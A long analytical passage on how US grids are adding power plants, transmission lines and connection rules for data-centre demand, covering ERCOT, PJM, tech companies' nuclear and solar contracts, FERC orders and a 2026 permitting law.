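ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, does not pay power plant owners simply for having a plant available in a future year. Owners earn money by selling electricity and short-term reserves, and they depend on high prices when supply is tight, which can reach $5,000 per MWh in a shortage. A plant that ran for 20 hours at that price would take in $100 per kW, slightly more than a new gas plant would get from a full year of PJM's capacity payments. In a mild year, it might get none of this shortage revenue.

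Under these rules, companies expanded solar capacity on the ERCOT grid from about 5 GW at the end of 2020 to more than 30 GW at the end of 2025, and battery capacity from a few hundred megawatts to more than 10 GW. Developers had plenty of sun and land, federal tax credits, and falling equipment prices. ERCOT also lets a plant connect before distant parts of the network are strengthened, provided it cuts its output when the lines are full.

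These figures aren't directly comparable with PJM's 525 MW, because solar farms produce nothing at night and many Texas batteries run for only an hour or two. PJM has recently counted solar at about 10% of its maximum output and four-hour batteries at about 50%. At those rates, 25 GW of solar and 10 GW of batteries would be at most 7.5 GW of unforced capacity, or 1.5 GW a year. Texas is still well ahead of PJM's last two auctions, but by much less than in the headline totals.

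The market was less successful at attracting gas plants. After a winter storm caused deadly blackouts in 2021, Texas politicians wanted more plants that could run on demand, and in 2023 voters approved a state fund that lends to gas developers at 3% interest. By the end of 2025, the state had agreed to loans for plants totalling about 3.5 GW. Several applicants had withdrawn, some because they couldn't get equipment in time or at an acceptable price. PJM faces the same obstacles, but proposes long commitments instead of public loans.

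Data centres probably led to only a minority of the power plants built in Texas so far. The solar boom was under way before forecasts included much demand from AI. Electricity use on the ERCOT grid rose by about a fifth between 2020 and 2024, but oilfields, factories, cryptocurrency miners and a growing population contributed to the increase as well as data centres. Average wholesale prices of around $30 per MWh, the starting point in Crosier and colleagues' model, don't indicate that data centres had used up the spare supply. Technology companies did help to finance particular wind and solar farms by agreeing to buy their output, and those projects are the clearest link between data centres and new plants in Texas.

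### What technology companies' contracts add

When a technology company signs a power purchase agreement, it changes who pays the plant's owner, but the electricity usually still goes into the shared grid. The contract adds supply if the plant would otherwise have stayed shut or unbuilt, but if the plant was already running, the data centre adds demand without adding supply.

The largest agreements for nuclear and geothermal power include both kinds.

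| Buyer and project | Capacity | Effect on supply | Status or announced start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Crane (Three Mile Island Unit 1), Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Restarts a reactor closed in 2019 | Planned for 2027 |
| Google: Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | Restarts a reactor closed in 2020 | Planned for 2029 |
| Amazon: Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | 1,920 MW | Takes over existing supply | Plant already running |
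| Meta: Clinton, Illinois | 1,121 MW | Keeps existing supply; 30 MW upgrade | Running; contract starts in 2027 |
| Meta: Perry and Davis-Besse, Ohio | 2,176 MW | Takes over existing supply | Plants already running |
| Meta: upgrades at three plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | 433 MW | Adds supply | Planned for the early 2030s |
| Meta: TerraPower and Oklo reactors | up to about 4,000 MW | Would add supply | Planned for 2030–2035 |
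| Google: Kairos reactors | up to 500 MW | Would add supply | First 50 MW planned for 2030 |
| Amazon: X-energy reactors, Washington State | 320 MW at first | Would add supply | Planned for the 2030s |
| Google: Fervo geothermal, Nevada | 115 MW | Would add supply | Planned for 2030 |

The agreements cover about 5.2 GW from plants that already run. Restarts and upgrades of reactors with proven designs would add about 1.9 GW. Up to 4.8 GW more depends on reactor types that no American company has yet operated commercially.

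Contracts with existing plants can still affect investment. Clinton's former owner planned to close it in 2017 but kept it open after Illinois agreed to a subsidy, which expires in 2027. Meta's payments will replace the subsidy, so they may prevent a closure. Amazon's contract with Susquehanna is less likely to do so, since nothing suggested that the plant was about to shut. The contract makes the plant's owner, Talen, more profitable, but Talen has no obligation to spend the profit on new plants, and the reactors count towards PJM's requirement with or without Amazon.

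Restarting a closed nuclear reactor is good value where it is possible. Constellation estimated that bringing back Three Mile Island Unit 1 would cost $1.6 billion, or about $1,900 per kW, well below BNP's figure for a new gas plant. Microsoft's 20-year contract made the project worth pursuing, and the federal government added a $1 billion loan in November 2025. Very few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. Rural electricity cooperatives agreed to buy power from one of them, Palisades in Michigan, which also received a federal loan, so a restart doesn't always need a technology company.

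EPRI says Meta's January 2026 agreements could support 6.6 GW. A third of that is the existing output of the Perry and Davis-Besse nuclear plants, and most of the rest would come from TerraPower and Oklo, two developers of new reactor designs. In August 2026 PJM removed a 750 MW Oklo project from its current round of grid connection applications because of deficient paperwork, and in September FERC rejected Oklo's complaint, according to Troutman Energy Report. An agreement with a reactor developer can pay for design work and help attract investors, but it does not mean that a plant is under construction.

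Geothermal projects are smaller and may start operating sooner. Fervo uses drilling methods from the oil industry to reach hot rock in places without natural hot springs. A 3.5 MW pilot in Nevada began supplying the grid that serves Google's data centres in 2023. For a larger 115 MW project, Google will pay the local utility, NV Energy, a special rate that covers the extra cost.

Technology companies have contracted for much more solar power than geothermal, often before construction. The solar agreements have probably added more new capacity to the grid so far than all the nuclear deals together, but they don't cover everything a data centre needs. A 500 MW data centre in PJM might draw 400 MW on average. About 1,600 MW of solar panels, producing a quarter of their maximum output on average, would generate as much electricity as it used over the year. PJM would count the panels as roughly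 160 MW of unforced capacity, while the data centre would raise the region's requirement by about 470 MW. The company would have matched its annual use with new solar power, but PJM would still be about 310 MW short of capacity.

Batteries can fill some of that gap, but most of those on the grid run for no more than four hours, which is too short for a long spell of cold, dark weather. In early 2026, Google and the utility Xcel announced a plan for 1,400 MW of wind, 200 MW of solar and a 300 MW battery in Minnesota. The battery, from Form Energy, could discharge for 100 hours. Nobody has yet run a battery of this type at anything near that size, so Google would be funding a large-scale test of the technology.

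## Planning and building transmission lines

A new power plant helps a distant data centre only if the network between them can carry its output. A company can build a data centre in one to two years, but a large transmission line usually takes about a decade from the first study to completion. Most of the lines planners have approved since 2023 are therefore due in the 2030s.

### From a need to a working line

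Planners begin with a computer model of the network in a future year, using the demand forecast and a list of the power plants they expect to be running. They remove one line or transformer at a time from the model and check whether the rest of the network would keep working. Federal reliability standards require that it does.

Suppose three identical lines supply a city, each able to carry 1,000 MW, and the city's peak demand is 1,800 MW. If one line fails at the peak, the other two carry 900 MW each. A 500 MW data centre would raise the peak to 2,300 MW, and a failure would then put 1,150 MW on each remaining line, 15% more than it can carry. The planner would have to act, even though the three lines together can carry 3,000 MW.

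The planner then compares solutions. PJM invites companies to propose projects, and its staff recommend a set of them to its board. If the board approves a project, it enters the regional plan and its developer can seek to recover the cost through rates that FERC regulates. The approval does not give the developer permission to build.

To build a transmission line, the developer generally needs a certificate from each state that the line crosses. State commissions examine the need for the line, its route and its effect on landowners. Federal agencies review any stretch that crosses federal land. The developer also has to buy rights of way and order equipment, including transformers that are in short supply, before crews can finish the line.

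| Step | Rough time for a large line |
|---|---|
| Planning study and selection | 1–2 years |
| Route design and applications | 1–2 years |
| State siting and federal permits | 1–4 years, occasionally more than ten |
| Land, equipment and construction | 2–4 years |

Texas proposed lines to the windy west of the state in 2005 and finished them in 2013, according to S&P Global (2025). That was quick for a project of its size, partly because one state commission handled the whole network after the legislature had settled whether the lines were needed. The 125-mile Ten West Link between Arizona and California took ten years from the Californian grid operator's approval to completion in 2024. Cardinal–Hickory Creek, a 102-mile line in Iowa and Wisconsin, took 13 years. SunZia, which carries wind power from New Mexico towards Arizona and California, spent nearly two decades in permitting and legal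 disputes, according to *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026).

Short lines can take much less time. In 2022 Dominion warned developers in Loudoun County, Virginia, that its network could not serve all their new data centres on time. PJM approved emergency reinforcements that year, and Dominion aimed to finish the first line, only a few miles long, in about three years. But even three years is longer than many customers allow for. Barraza's *Signed, Sealed, Delivered* reports that El Paso Electric, a utility in Texas and New Mexico, said power plants and lines often take longer to build than large customers and developers expect.

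### What planners have approved

PJM has approved three large sets of projects since late 2023. Texas, MISO (the grid operator for much of the Midwest) and SPP (its counterpart on the Great Plains) each have their own plan.

| Plan | Approved | Cost | Main new lines | Due | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | December 2023 | about $5 billion | Several 500 kV lines, one of 67 miles in Maryland | from 2027 | Up to 7.5 GW of data centres; closure of 11 GW of plants |
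| PJM | February 2025 | about $6.7 billion | About 375 miles at 765 kV in Virginia, West Virginia and Maryland | from 2029 | Demand growth; changes in power plants |
| PJM | February 2026 | about $12 billion | Includes 220 miles in Ohio and a 185-mile underground line in Virginia | by about 2032 | Demand growth, mostly data centres |
| Texas | 765 kV chosen April 2025 | about $33 billion | About 2,500 miles at 765 kV | 2030–2034 | Oilfields, data centres, other industry |
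| MISO | December 2024 | $21.8 billion | About 3,600 miles, half of it at 765 kV | 2032–2034 | New and retiring plants; demand growth |
| SPP | October 2024 | $7.7 billion | 2,333 miles new, 495 rebuilt | into the 2030s | Demand growth; reliability |
| SPP | November 2025 | about $8.6 billion | A 765 kV backbone | into the 2030s | Demand growth; reliability |

The plans add up to about $95 billion, or roughly two and a half years of investor-owned utilities' transmission spending at the 2025 rate. Texas's statewide plan accounts for $33 billion of this, including about $14 billion for lines in the Permian Basin, the oil region in the west of the state. The Department of Energy's draft *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) incorrectly gives the full $33 billion as the cost of the Permian lines.

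Planners generally justify a whole set of projects together and do not assign a percentage of the cost to data centres. PJM comes closest, with a January 2025 forecast in which data centres made up about 30 GW of the roughly 32 GW rise in peak demand between 2024 and 2030. They are clearly the main reason for its latest plan. In the Permian, planners expected a little over half of demand to come from oil and gas, and the rest from a mixture of data centres, cryptocurrency miners and other industry. AI had the least influence on MISO's plan. MISO based it on scenarios drawn up between 2021 and 2023, and designed it mainly to cope with a changing fleet of power plants.

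A single percentage would be hard to defend anyway. In the example of the three lines, the city could grow by 200 MW before it needed an upgrade. If its ordinary demand grew by 50 MW a year, it would reach that limit in four years without a data centre. A data centre that makes the upgrade necessary now brings it forward by four years. Whether it "caused" the whole cost or only the cost of building four years early depends on how "caused" is defined.

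### Why so many of the lines are 765 kV

The United States has about 2,400 miles of 765 kV line, most of it in the territory of the utility AEP. The Texas, MISO and PJM plans would add about twice as much again. The attraction is that a long line's capacity rises with the square of its voltage:

**Natural load = voltage² ÷ surge impedance**

Surge impedance depends mainly on how the wires are arranged. It is roughly 290 ohms for a typical 345 kV line, which gives a natural load of about 410 MW, and 260 ohms for a 765 kV line, which gives about 2,250 MW. When a long line carries more than its natural load, its voltage starts to sag and the operator has to support it with extra equipment. Short lines can carry far more than their natural load, because their limit is how hot the wires may get.

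Over a long distance, one 765 kV line can carry as much power as about five 345 kV lines, on a strip of land perhaps a third wider than a single 345 kV line needs. ERCOT estimated that its 765 kV plan would cost about 7% more than a 345 kV alternative. That small premium would be wasted if demand stopped growing.

In 2007, PJM approved PATH, a 765 kV line of about 275 miles from the John Amos power plant in West Virginia to Maryland. Demand then fell short of the forecast, and PJM cancelled the line in 2012. FERC let the developers seek about $120 million from customers for the unbuilt line. One of the lines that PJM approved in February 2025 runs from the same power plant to the Maryland county where PATH would have ended. The new line also depends on a forecast of demand several years ahead, but the evidence for it is better than what planners had in 2007.

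### Approvals and construction

American developers completed 888 miles of new line at 345 kV or above in 2024, according to FERC figures cited by Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025), a group that campaigns for more transmission. Of these, 554 miles were at 500 kV and 334 at 345 kV. FERC had first counted 322 miles for 2024, and it also raised its figure for 2023 from 55 miles to about 450. It is likely to raise its first count for 2025 too, so 2024 is the safer benchmark.

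The 2024 total is low by past standards. The group's *Fewer New Miles* (2025) reports that developers built nearly 4,000 miles in 2013, when Texas finished its lines for wind power. An earlier edition gives averages of about 1,700 miles a year for 2010–2014 and 925 for 2015–2019, or roughly 1,300 a year over the decade. The 2024 total is also less than a fifth of the 5,000 miles a year that federal planners' most conservative scenario implies, according to pv magazine USA's *Transmission build last year was at one-fifth the pace needed* (2025).

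The Department of Energy counts about 85,000 circuit-miles of line that companies built, upgraded or rebuilt between 2016 and 2024, or more than 9,000 a year. (A mile of line carrying two circuits counts as two circuit-miles.) The total includes replacements and lines as small as 69 kV, so most of it is smaller lines and work on existing routes. Established utilities working in their own territories accounted for 98% of the total.

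AI contributed little to the miles completed in 2024, because planners had approved the largest projects years before the boom. Its effect should appear later. The new lines with lengths in the table total about 9,300 miles. If companies finished them evenly between 2027 and 2034, they would complete about 1,160 miles a year. Other projects would add to that, though some of SPP's lines are below 345 kV. The approved plans could lift construction above the 2024 level and perhaps back to the average of the 2010s, but not near 5,000 miles a year.

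Even that assumes no delays, and the 67-mile Maryland line is already running late. PJM wanted it by June 2027. Its developer, PSEG, applied for a state certificate at the end of 2024, and in 2025 Maryland's commission scheduled a decision for February 2027, which would leave four months to build the line, too little time for any company.

Delaying a good transmission line is expensive. S&P Global reports an analysis of eight sets of large projects, which found that each year of delay cost consumers $150–370 million for every $1 billion invested, after subtracting the cost of the lines. The analysis covered "well-planned, large-scale transmission", so the range is weak evidence of what delay would cost for a marginal project or one that planners sized for data centres that are never built.

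### Who else can use the lines

Reinforcing the shared network for a data centre can leave room for other customers. If the city in the example built a fourth 1,000 MW line, it could safely serve 3,000 MW instead of 2,000 MW. The data centre would bring the peak to 2,300 MW, leaving 700 MW for other customers. Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, told Barraza that new poles, lines and equipment for large customers also strengthen supply to surrounding communities. That benefit is real but local, and another data centre may use the spare capacity before a new factory or housing estate does.

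Regional lines spread the benefit further, particularly in MISO and SPP, where they connect many towns, wind farms and power plants. PJM's lines have a narrower purpose. Several carry power east to Virginia, and Maryland landowners on the route can reasonably object to living beside a line whose main new users are in another state.

The largest gains may come from links between regions, which planners have mostly left out. The Department of Energy found that wholesale prices in Texas and its neighbours differed by an average of $31–48 per MWh over 2012–2023, depending on the link. A 1,000 MW link that captured the whole price gap in every hour would be worth about $270–420 million a year. By the earlier rule of $100 million a year for each $1 billion of assets, this would support an investment of $2.7–4.2 billion. The true figure would be lower because the link would narrow the price gap,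 but the result is still large for 1,000 MW of capacity. Price gaps within regions are usually smaller.

S&P Global (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a study published by National Grid, which owns transmission lines. When the study's model included the option of building larger lines and links between regions, the net benefit was about three times as high as when it did not, with most of the gain in PJM. National Grid would profit from such lines, but the Department of Energy's price data support the same conclusion.

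Data centres do little to bring about transmission links between regions. A company that needs power in Virginia wants a line to Virginia, and will seldom wait for two regional operators to agree on how to share the cost of one that also helps Tennessee. Grid Strategies' *2025 Transmission Planning and Development Report Card* gives planning between regions an average grade of about C−. Texas has another reason to avoid large links, since it wants to keep its grid outside FERC's jurisdiction.

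New lines can also make more wind and solar farms possible. When developers finished the Ten West Link, California's grid operator had more than 7 GW of renewable projects seeking to connect through it, according to EE Power's *Transmission Line Construction Too Slow to Meet Future Demand*. The line can carry 3.2 GW, so not all of them can use it at once. The Salt River Project, a public utility in Arizona, has arranged to take 600 MW of wind power from the SunZia project. In Texas, lines that take power to the oilfields can carry solar and wind power east when the oilfields need less.

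However, a line will carry power from whatever plants connect to it. Georgia Power plans to build more than 1,000 miles of lines over ten years, while also building thousands of megawatts of gas plants. The kind of power a new line carries will depend on whether planners place it to reach good wind sites or to connect a gas plant to a data centre.

### Federal rules

FERC's main attempt to improve planning is Order 1920, which it issued in May 2024. The order requires the regions FERC regulates to plan at least 20 years ahead, test several scenarios, and weigh a set list of benefits, such as lower fuel costs and fewer blackouts, instead of treating each problem separately. They must repeat this planning every five years and consult the states on how to divide the cost.

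The order suits lasting growth better than the current rush. Planners can start their first cycle up to two years after the filing deadline for their new rules, and then have three years to select projects. Some may not choose a line until about 2030, and the order doesn't require them to choose any. Grid Strategies found clearer progress in regions that had adopted such planning early, though those regions may have already been more willing to build.

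Congress has now gone further. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA, on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). It changes the rules for planning, siting and paying for lines:

- **Planning.** Grid planners must plan lines between regions, which Order 1920 did not require in full. Lala (2026), in *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*, also describes a duty on the Department of Energy to study congestion, with an option to designate areas for public financing.
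- **Siting.** A developer can ask FERC for a permit if a state has neither approved nor rejected its line after a year. FERC has had a version of this power since 2005, but St. John explains that court decisions made it hard to use.
- **Cost.** The law creates a federal framework for dividing the cost of lines. Representative Josh Harder called this "by far probably the most important part" of the bill in an interview with DiGangi (2026), in *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*.

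If the Maryland line had qualified under the siting rule, PSEG could have turned to FERC for a permit at the beginning of 2026, more than a year before the state's planned decision. States may also decide faster if they know that a developer can get a permit another way. But landowners may still oppose a line that has a federal permit, and opponents can still go to court within the law's tighter limits.

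FERC must now turn much of the law into detailed rules, and McCarthy (2026) writes in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* that the main question is the order in which it does so. The commission took about two years to go from a proposal to Order 1920. If the BAAJA rules took as long, they would be ready around the end of 2028, and a line that planners selected soon afterwards might open in the late 2030s. Projects already in a regional plan should benefit sooner, through faster permits.

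Supporters expect the law to reduce inefficient utility investment as well as help large lines. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) lists this reduction among the law's aims, referring to the local projects that utilities have favoured. Some environmental groups opposed the law even though they liked its transmission provisions. The Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the weaker environmental reviews would also help fossil fuels, and it estimated through modelling that the transmission reforms would bring "real but modest" climate benefits.

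### Upgrading existing lines

Trabish (2026), in *Power system plans to meet large-load demand miss near-term solutions*, reports that some analysts think better equipment on existing lines could be a quicker and cheaper way to make room for large loads. In their view, regional planners are overlooking this option and concentrating on giving those loads flexible access to the grid as it is.

The cheapest equipment is a set of sensors that track wind and temperature. A utility usually assumes hot, still weather when it decides how much power a line can carry, because a hot wire sags. With the sensors, it can send more power through the line when the weather cools the wire, a method called dynamic line rating. PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, began using this method in 2022. Other devices redirect power from full lines to emptier ones. A utility can install either type of equipment within a year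 or two.

In the three-line example, the data centre would overload the remaining two lines by 15% after a failure. A breeze would often provide that much extra capacity, but might not on a hot, still afternoon when the city's demand peaked. The sensors would solve the problem only if the data centre could cut its draw by 300 MW in those hours. The sensors would save money by relieving congestion during the rest of the year, although the Department of Energy finds that most congestion costs arise in 5% of hours, when the network is under the most strain.

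Reconductoring adds more capacity. Crews replace the old wires with ones that have a stronger, lighter core and can carry up to about twice as much current, often on the same towers. If the city reconductored all three lines and each could then carry 2,000 MW, the network could safely serve 4,000 MW, enough for 2,200 MW of data centres without a new route. According to St. John, a 2024 study by the University of California, Berkeley, and the think tank GridLab found that widespread reconductoring could quadruple the pace at which the country adds transmission capacity by 2035.

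The arithmetic leaves out several difficulties with rewiring the lines. While crews rewire the first line, only two are in service, and if one of those failed, the last could carry just 1,000 MW. The city would have to schedule the work for periods of low demand, pay for a temporary line, or use crews who can work on live wires. Some old towers can't hold the new wires at the required tension, and the substations at each end may need larger equipment. New wires also barely change the natural load of a long line, because the voltage stays the same and the surge impedance changes little. Reconductoring therefore can't make a 200-mile 345 kV line equivalent to a 765 kV one, though it can be very effective on a 30-mile line near a city.

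Utilities have little financial reason to look for these savings. At the earlier rate of 7.5%, a utility that installed $1 million of sensors instead of doing a $50 million rebuild would earn a return of $75,000 in the first year rather than $3.75 million. Regulators therefore have to ask utilities to compare the options. Order 1920 requires planners to consider dynamic ratings, power-flow devices and advanced conductors, and BAAJA calls for a federal rule on using such technology. The law also exempts reconductoring on existing routes from federal environmental review, though this will save little time on private land, where that review seldom applies.

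The Department of Energy is providing $1.9 billion for advanced transmission projects, according to Utility Dive's *Transmission*. That is about 5% of what investor-owned utilities spent on transmission in 2025. The money could fund enough projects to show cautious utilities how the equipment performs, but it will not pay for rebuilding the network.

The case for upgrading the existing grid first is convincing for a data centre of a few hundred megawatts near a strong part of the grid, but it fails for a cluster of several gigawatts that draws power from another state. Virginia and parts of Texas have clusters of that size. Planners there need new lines, and can use upgrades to serve some customers until those lines are ready.

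Upgrades also offer the best chance of using demand from data centres to renew old equipment. Utilities often replace lines from the 1960s and 1970s with lines of the same size. Order 1920 requires them to tell regional planners which large lines they expect to replace within ten years, so that the planners can check whether a bigger line would meet a regional need. A nearby data centre could justify the extra capacity, and a town on the same line would also get new towers and wires.

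## Setting the terms on which data centres connect

A data centre that needs power before new lines and plants are ready can connect if the utility and grid operator agree on interim terms. Those terms also affect how much new infrastructure gets built. Guaranteeing a customer's service gives the utility a reason to strengthen the network, while a customer that generates its own power or switches off when supplies run short needs less from the grid.

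### Four kinds of connection

| Terms | What gets built | How soon | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service after upgrades | Network upgrades, and plants to meet the higher peak | About three years with short lines, often ten with large ones | Customers who can use the spare capacity |
| Service if the customer brings new capacity | A plant or battery to match the data centre's demand | About 44 months for a gas plant, less for batteries | Customers who would otherwise face a shortage |
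| Interruptible service | Controls, and often batteries or backup generators | Once the local substation is ready | Customers who share the grid's fixed costs |
| On-site generation with no grid connection | A private power plant | When generators and fuel arrive, sometimes within a year | Hardly anyone, unless the plant joins the grid later |

In the earlier example, three lines could safely supply a city with 2,000 MW, and a 500 MW data centre would raise the peak to 2,300 MW. With interruptible service, the city could connect the data centre without a fourth line if it drew no more than 200 MW when everyone else's demand peaked. With equipment that cut its draw by 300 MW the moment a line failed, the data centre could run at full power until then. But if the region had too few power plants, the data centre would have to cut its draw even with all three lines working.

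Data centres can also combine these terms. In December 2025 FERC told PJM to create three new services for data centres that share a grid connection with a power plant, an arrangement called co-location. FERC (2026) returned to the three services in June 2026:

- **Interim non-firm service** lets the data centre draw power when the network has room, until the upgrades for full service are complete.
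- **Firm contract demand** guarantees a fixed number of megawatts. A 500 MW data centre with a 400 MW plant might buy 100 MW, and would have to cut its use to 100 MW if the plant failed.
- **Non-firm contract demand** also has a fixed limit, but the grid operator can interrupt it.

Customers on the permanent non-firm service pay no capacity charge because PJM doesn't have to plan generation for them (Mondaq, *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*). At the latest auction price, this would save a 500 MW data centre about $56 million a year. PJM would also have no reason to buy capacity for that data centre.

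### What the federal government asked for

In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to consider standard procedures and agreements for connecting large loads to the transmission system. The proposal would have had grid operators study large loads together with power plants, because a plant beside a data centre may reduce the upgrades that either would need alone. The proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

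The main legal difficulty was that states regulate the sale of power to final customers, including data centres. FERC responded on 18 June 2026 with separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, a narrower step than a national rule. The orders told the operators to justify their existing rules or explain how they would change them.

FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the one addressed to PJM, covers new industrial or commercial customers with a peak of at least 50 MW that connect above 69 kV. It found that PJM's rules appeared unjust and unreasonable because they lacked four things:

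- Clear procedures for applications, studies and operation.
- Transparent upgrade costs, and agreements to recover them if a data centre never arrives.
- Interim and non-firm services for customers willing to limit their use.
- A suitable connection process for power plants that serve a nearby large load.

FERC framed the first three as rules for the utility or other company that buys transmission service for the data centre, which leaves states in charge of retail service. It gave PJM 60 days to respond and 30 days to report on how it would secure enough generation. It also said the changes should not disrupt existing commercial arrangements.

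The orders did not themselves change any rules, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to produce them, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

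### The example set by SPP

FERC held up SPP, the grid operator on the Great Plains, as an example. In January 2026 FERC approved SPP's new study process for large loads. Applicants pay a non-refundable $10,000 fee and a $100,000 study deposit, plus another $200,000 if they need a study of very fast electrical disturbances. FERC expects the deposits to discourage speculative requests, but they are so small compared with the cost of a large data centre that a developer could easily afford to apply in three places.

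The operating rules are more demanding. The transmission operator must be able to disconnect the data centre remotely, and the data centre may not normally change its draw by more than 20 MW a minute. At that rate, a 500 MW site would take 25 minutes to shut down. An AI data centre's draw can change much faster, so it would need batteries or software to comply.

SPP also created a separate connection process for power plants that serve a large load no more than two substations away. If the plant's output always matches the data centre's demand, the two together have little effect on the rest of the network, so SPP has less to study. In return, the plant is allowed to serve only that load.

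In June FERC approved an interruptible service in SPP that lasts up to seven years. It lets data centres draw power while they wait for enough generation or network upgrades to qualify for firm service. The time limit gives customers a reason to support investment in that capacity instead of relying on interruptible power indefinitely. Seven years should be enough to build a gas plant if the developer already has a turbine on order. But customers waiting for a large transmission line could reach the limit before the line is ready.

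### PJM's plan to cut data centres first

PJM spent more than a year looking for a way to connect data centres that had no new power supply behind them. In 2025 it proposed a class for new large loads. It would not buy capacity for them and would cut their power before other customers'. Critics objected and PJM revised the proposal, according to Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned, PJM Revises Sept. 15 (UPDATED)*. PJM's market monitor wanted to go further and let PJM reject large loads, but RTO Insider reports that FERC denied the monitor's complaint. Governor Shapiro of Pennsylvania agreed that PJM lacked a way to manage the growth but opposed "rationing" connections.

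PJM filed a new version in August 2026. Under the *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), a new data centre without its own new capacity could connect, but would have to use less grid power in an emergency before utilities cut off households. It could switch to backup generators to do so. PJM would also keep a register of large loads, with their size, location and backup equipment.

A data centre would avoid being cut first only if its supplier brought new capacity at least equal to the data centre's peak demand. The American Public Power Association says PJM would divide any cuts among areas in proportion to the new large load each had without such capacity. If PJM needed to cut 600 MW, and one area had 2 GW of data centres without new capacity while another had 1 GW, the first would cut 400 MW and the second 200 MW. States and local utilities would then decide which customers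 to cut, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*.

PJM also proposed to leave unsupported data centres out of its capacity targets, starting with the auction for 2029/30. If there were 5 GW of them, PJM would buy about 4.7 GW less capacity. Other customers would pay less, and a data centre that wanted reliable power would have a strong reason to contract for a new plant. But if data-centre owners accepted a few hours of interruption, nobody would build the 4.7 GW.

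On 9 October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads. It found that the plan's curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). FERC kept two small parts of the plan, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) reports that the decision left the matter largely to the states.

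PJM had tried to anticipate this objection by assigning cuts to areas and letting states choose which customers to cut. *PJM Connect & Manage* by PJM (2026) set out an earlier version, which relied on FERC's authority over transmission. But PJM was dealing mainly with a shortage of power plants, and states have authority over what generation their utilities use. Texas has less of a problem because one state oversees nearly the whole grid. A 2025 Texas law requires new loads of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets their utility cut them off during a power emergency. PJM's 13 states would each have to adopt such a rule, and a state that refused could still draw on the shared supply.

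### The November filings and what is undecided

The grid operators filed their responses to the June orders on 16 November, about three months after the original deadline. PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs.

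A joint study would model a power project and a nearby data centre together, which could prevent unnecessary upgrades. The storage developer Eolian told FERC that PJM had once studied its project without counting the demand likely to appear nearby, and had assigned it expensive upgrades. Eolian says the project, which could have served that demand, was cancelled as a result. A joint study could also make the two projects depend more on each other, because its results might no longer hold if the data centre withdrew.

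FERC has not ruled on the filings. Under the June schedule, interested parties have 30 days to comment, which would take the process to mid-December. FERC must then decide if each proposal addresses its concerns or if it should write the rules itself.

PJM still lacks a region-wide way to cut power to unsupported data centres before other customers. The June orders don't apply to regions without a regional grid operator, such as much of the Southeast, although White & Case notes that FERC kept the Energy Department's request open for possible action there. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states say FERC has not settled how to divide network upgrade costs.

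### How much room flexibility could make

The grid has enough equipment to meet peak demand, so some of that equipment is idle most of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates how much new demand this idle capacity could serve if the new users switched off at the busiest times.

The study used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 areas that account for about 95% of US peak demand. It treated each area's highest summer and winter peaks as the most the system could serve in those seasons. It then added a constant new load to every hour and assumed that this load would drop by the excess whenever the total went over the limit. It increased the new load until the energy lost to these cuts reached a chosen share of what the load could have used in a year.

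| Energy lost to cuts | New demand the grid could serve | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

A loss of 0.25% equals 22 hours a year at full power. The cuts are spread over 85 hours, so the new load would lose only about a quarter of its power on average during them. At that rate, a data centre would take 400 years to lose as much computing to the cuts as it would lose by opening one year late, so an owner might gladly accept an interruptible connection that came a year earlier.

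The study is a first estimate of spare generating capacity and leaves out most of what decides whether a particular site can connect. It doesn't model transmission lines, so spare power in one part of an area may not be able to reach a data centre in another. It also assumes that enough plants are available in every season to meet the highest past peak, but owners usually take plants and lines out of service for maintenance in spring and autumn. PJM told FERC in October that near-constant demand from data centres makes those seasons harder to manage, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026).

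The estimate for PJM at the 0.5% level was about 18 GW, well below the roughly 30 GW of data-centre growth that PJM forecast for 2024–2030. Data centres that opened after the study's last year of data may already have used some of that room without agreeing to any cuts. The assumption that the system can comfortably serve its old peaks is also less safe in PJM than elsewhere, because PJM is short of capacity.

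Using existing spare capacity still costs money. A constant 98 GW of demand would consume about 850 TWh a year, a fifth of all US electricity use in 2025. To supply it, existing plants would burn much more fuel, and the more expensive ones would run more often. Flexible data centres could therefore raise wholesale prices for everyone even if they don't raise peak demand.

### Later studies and trials

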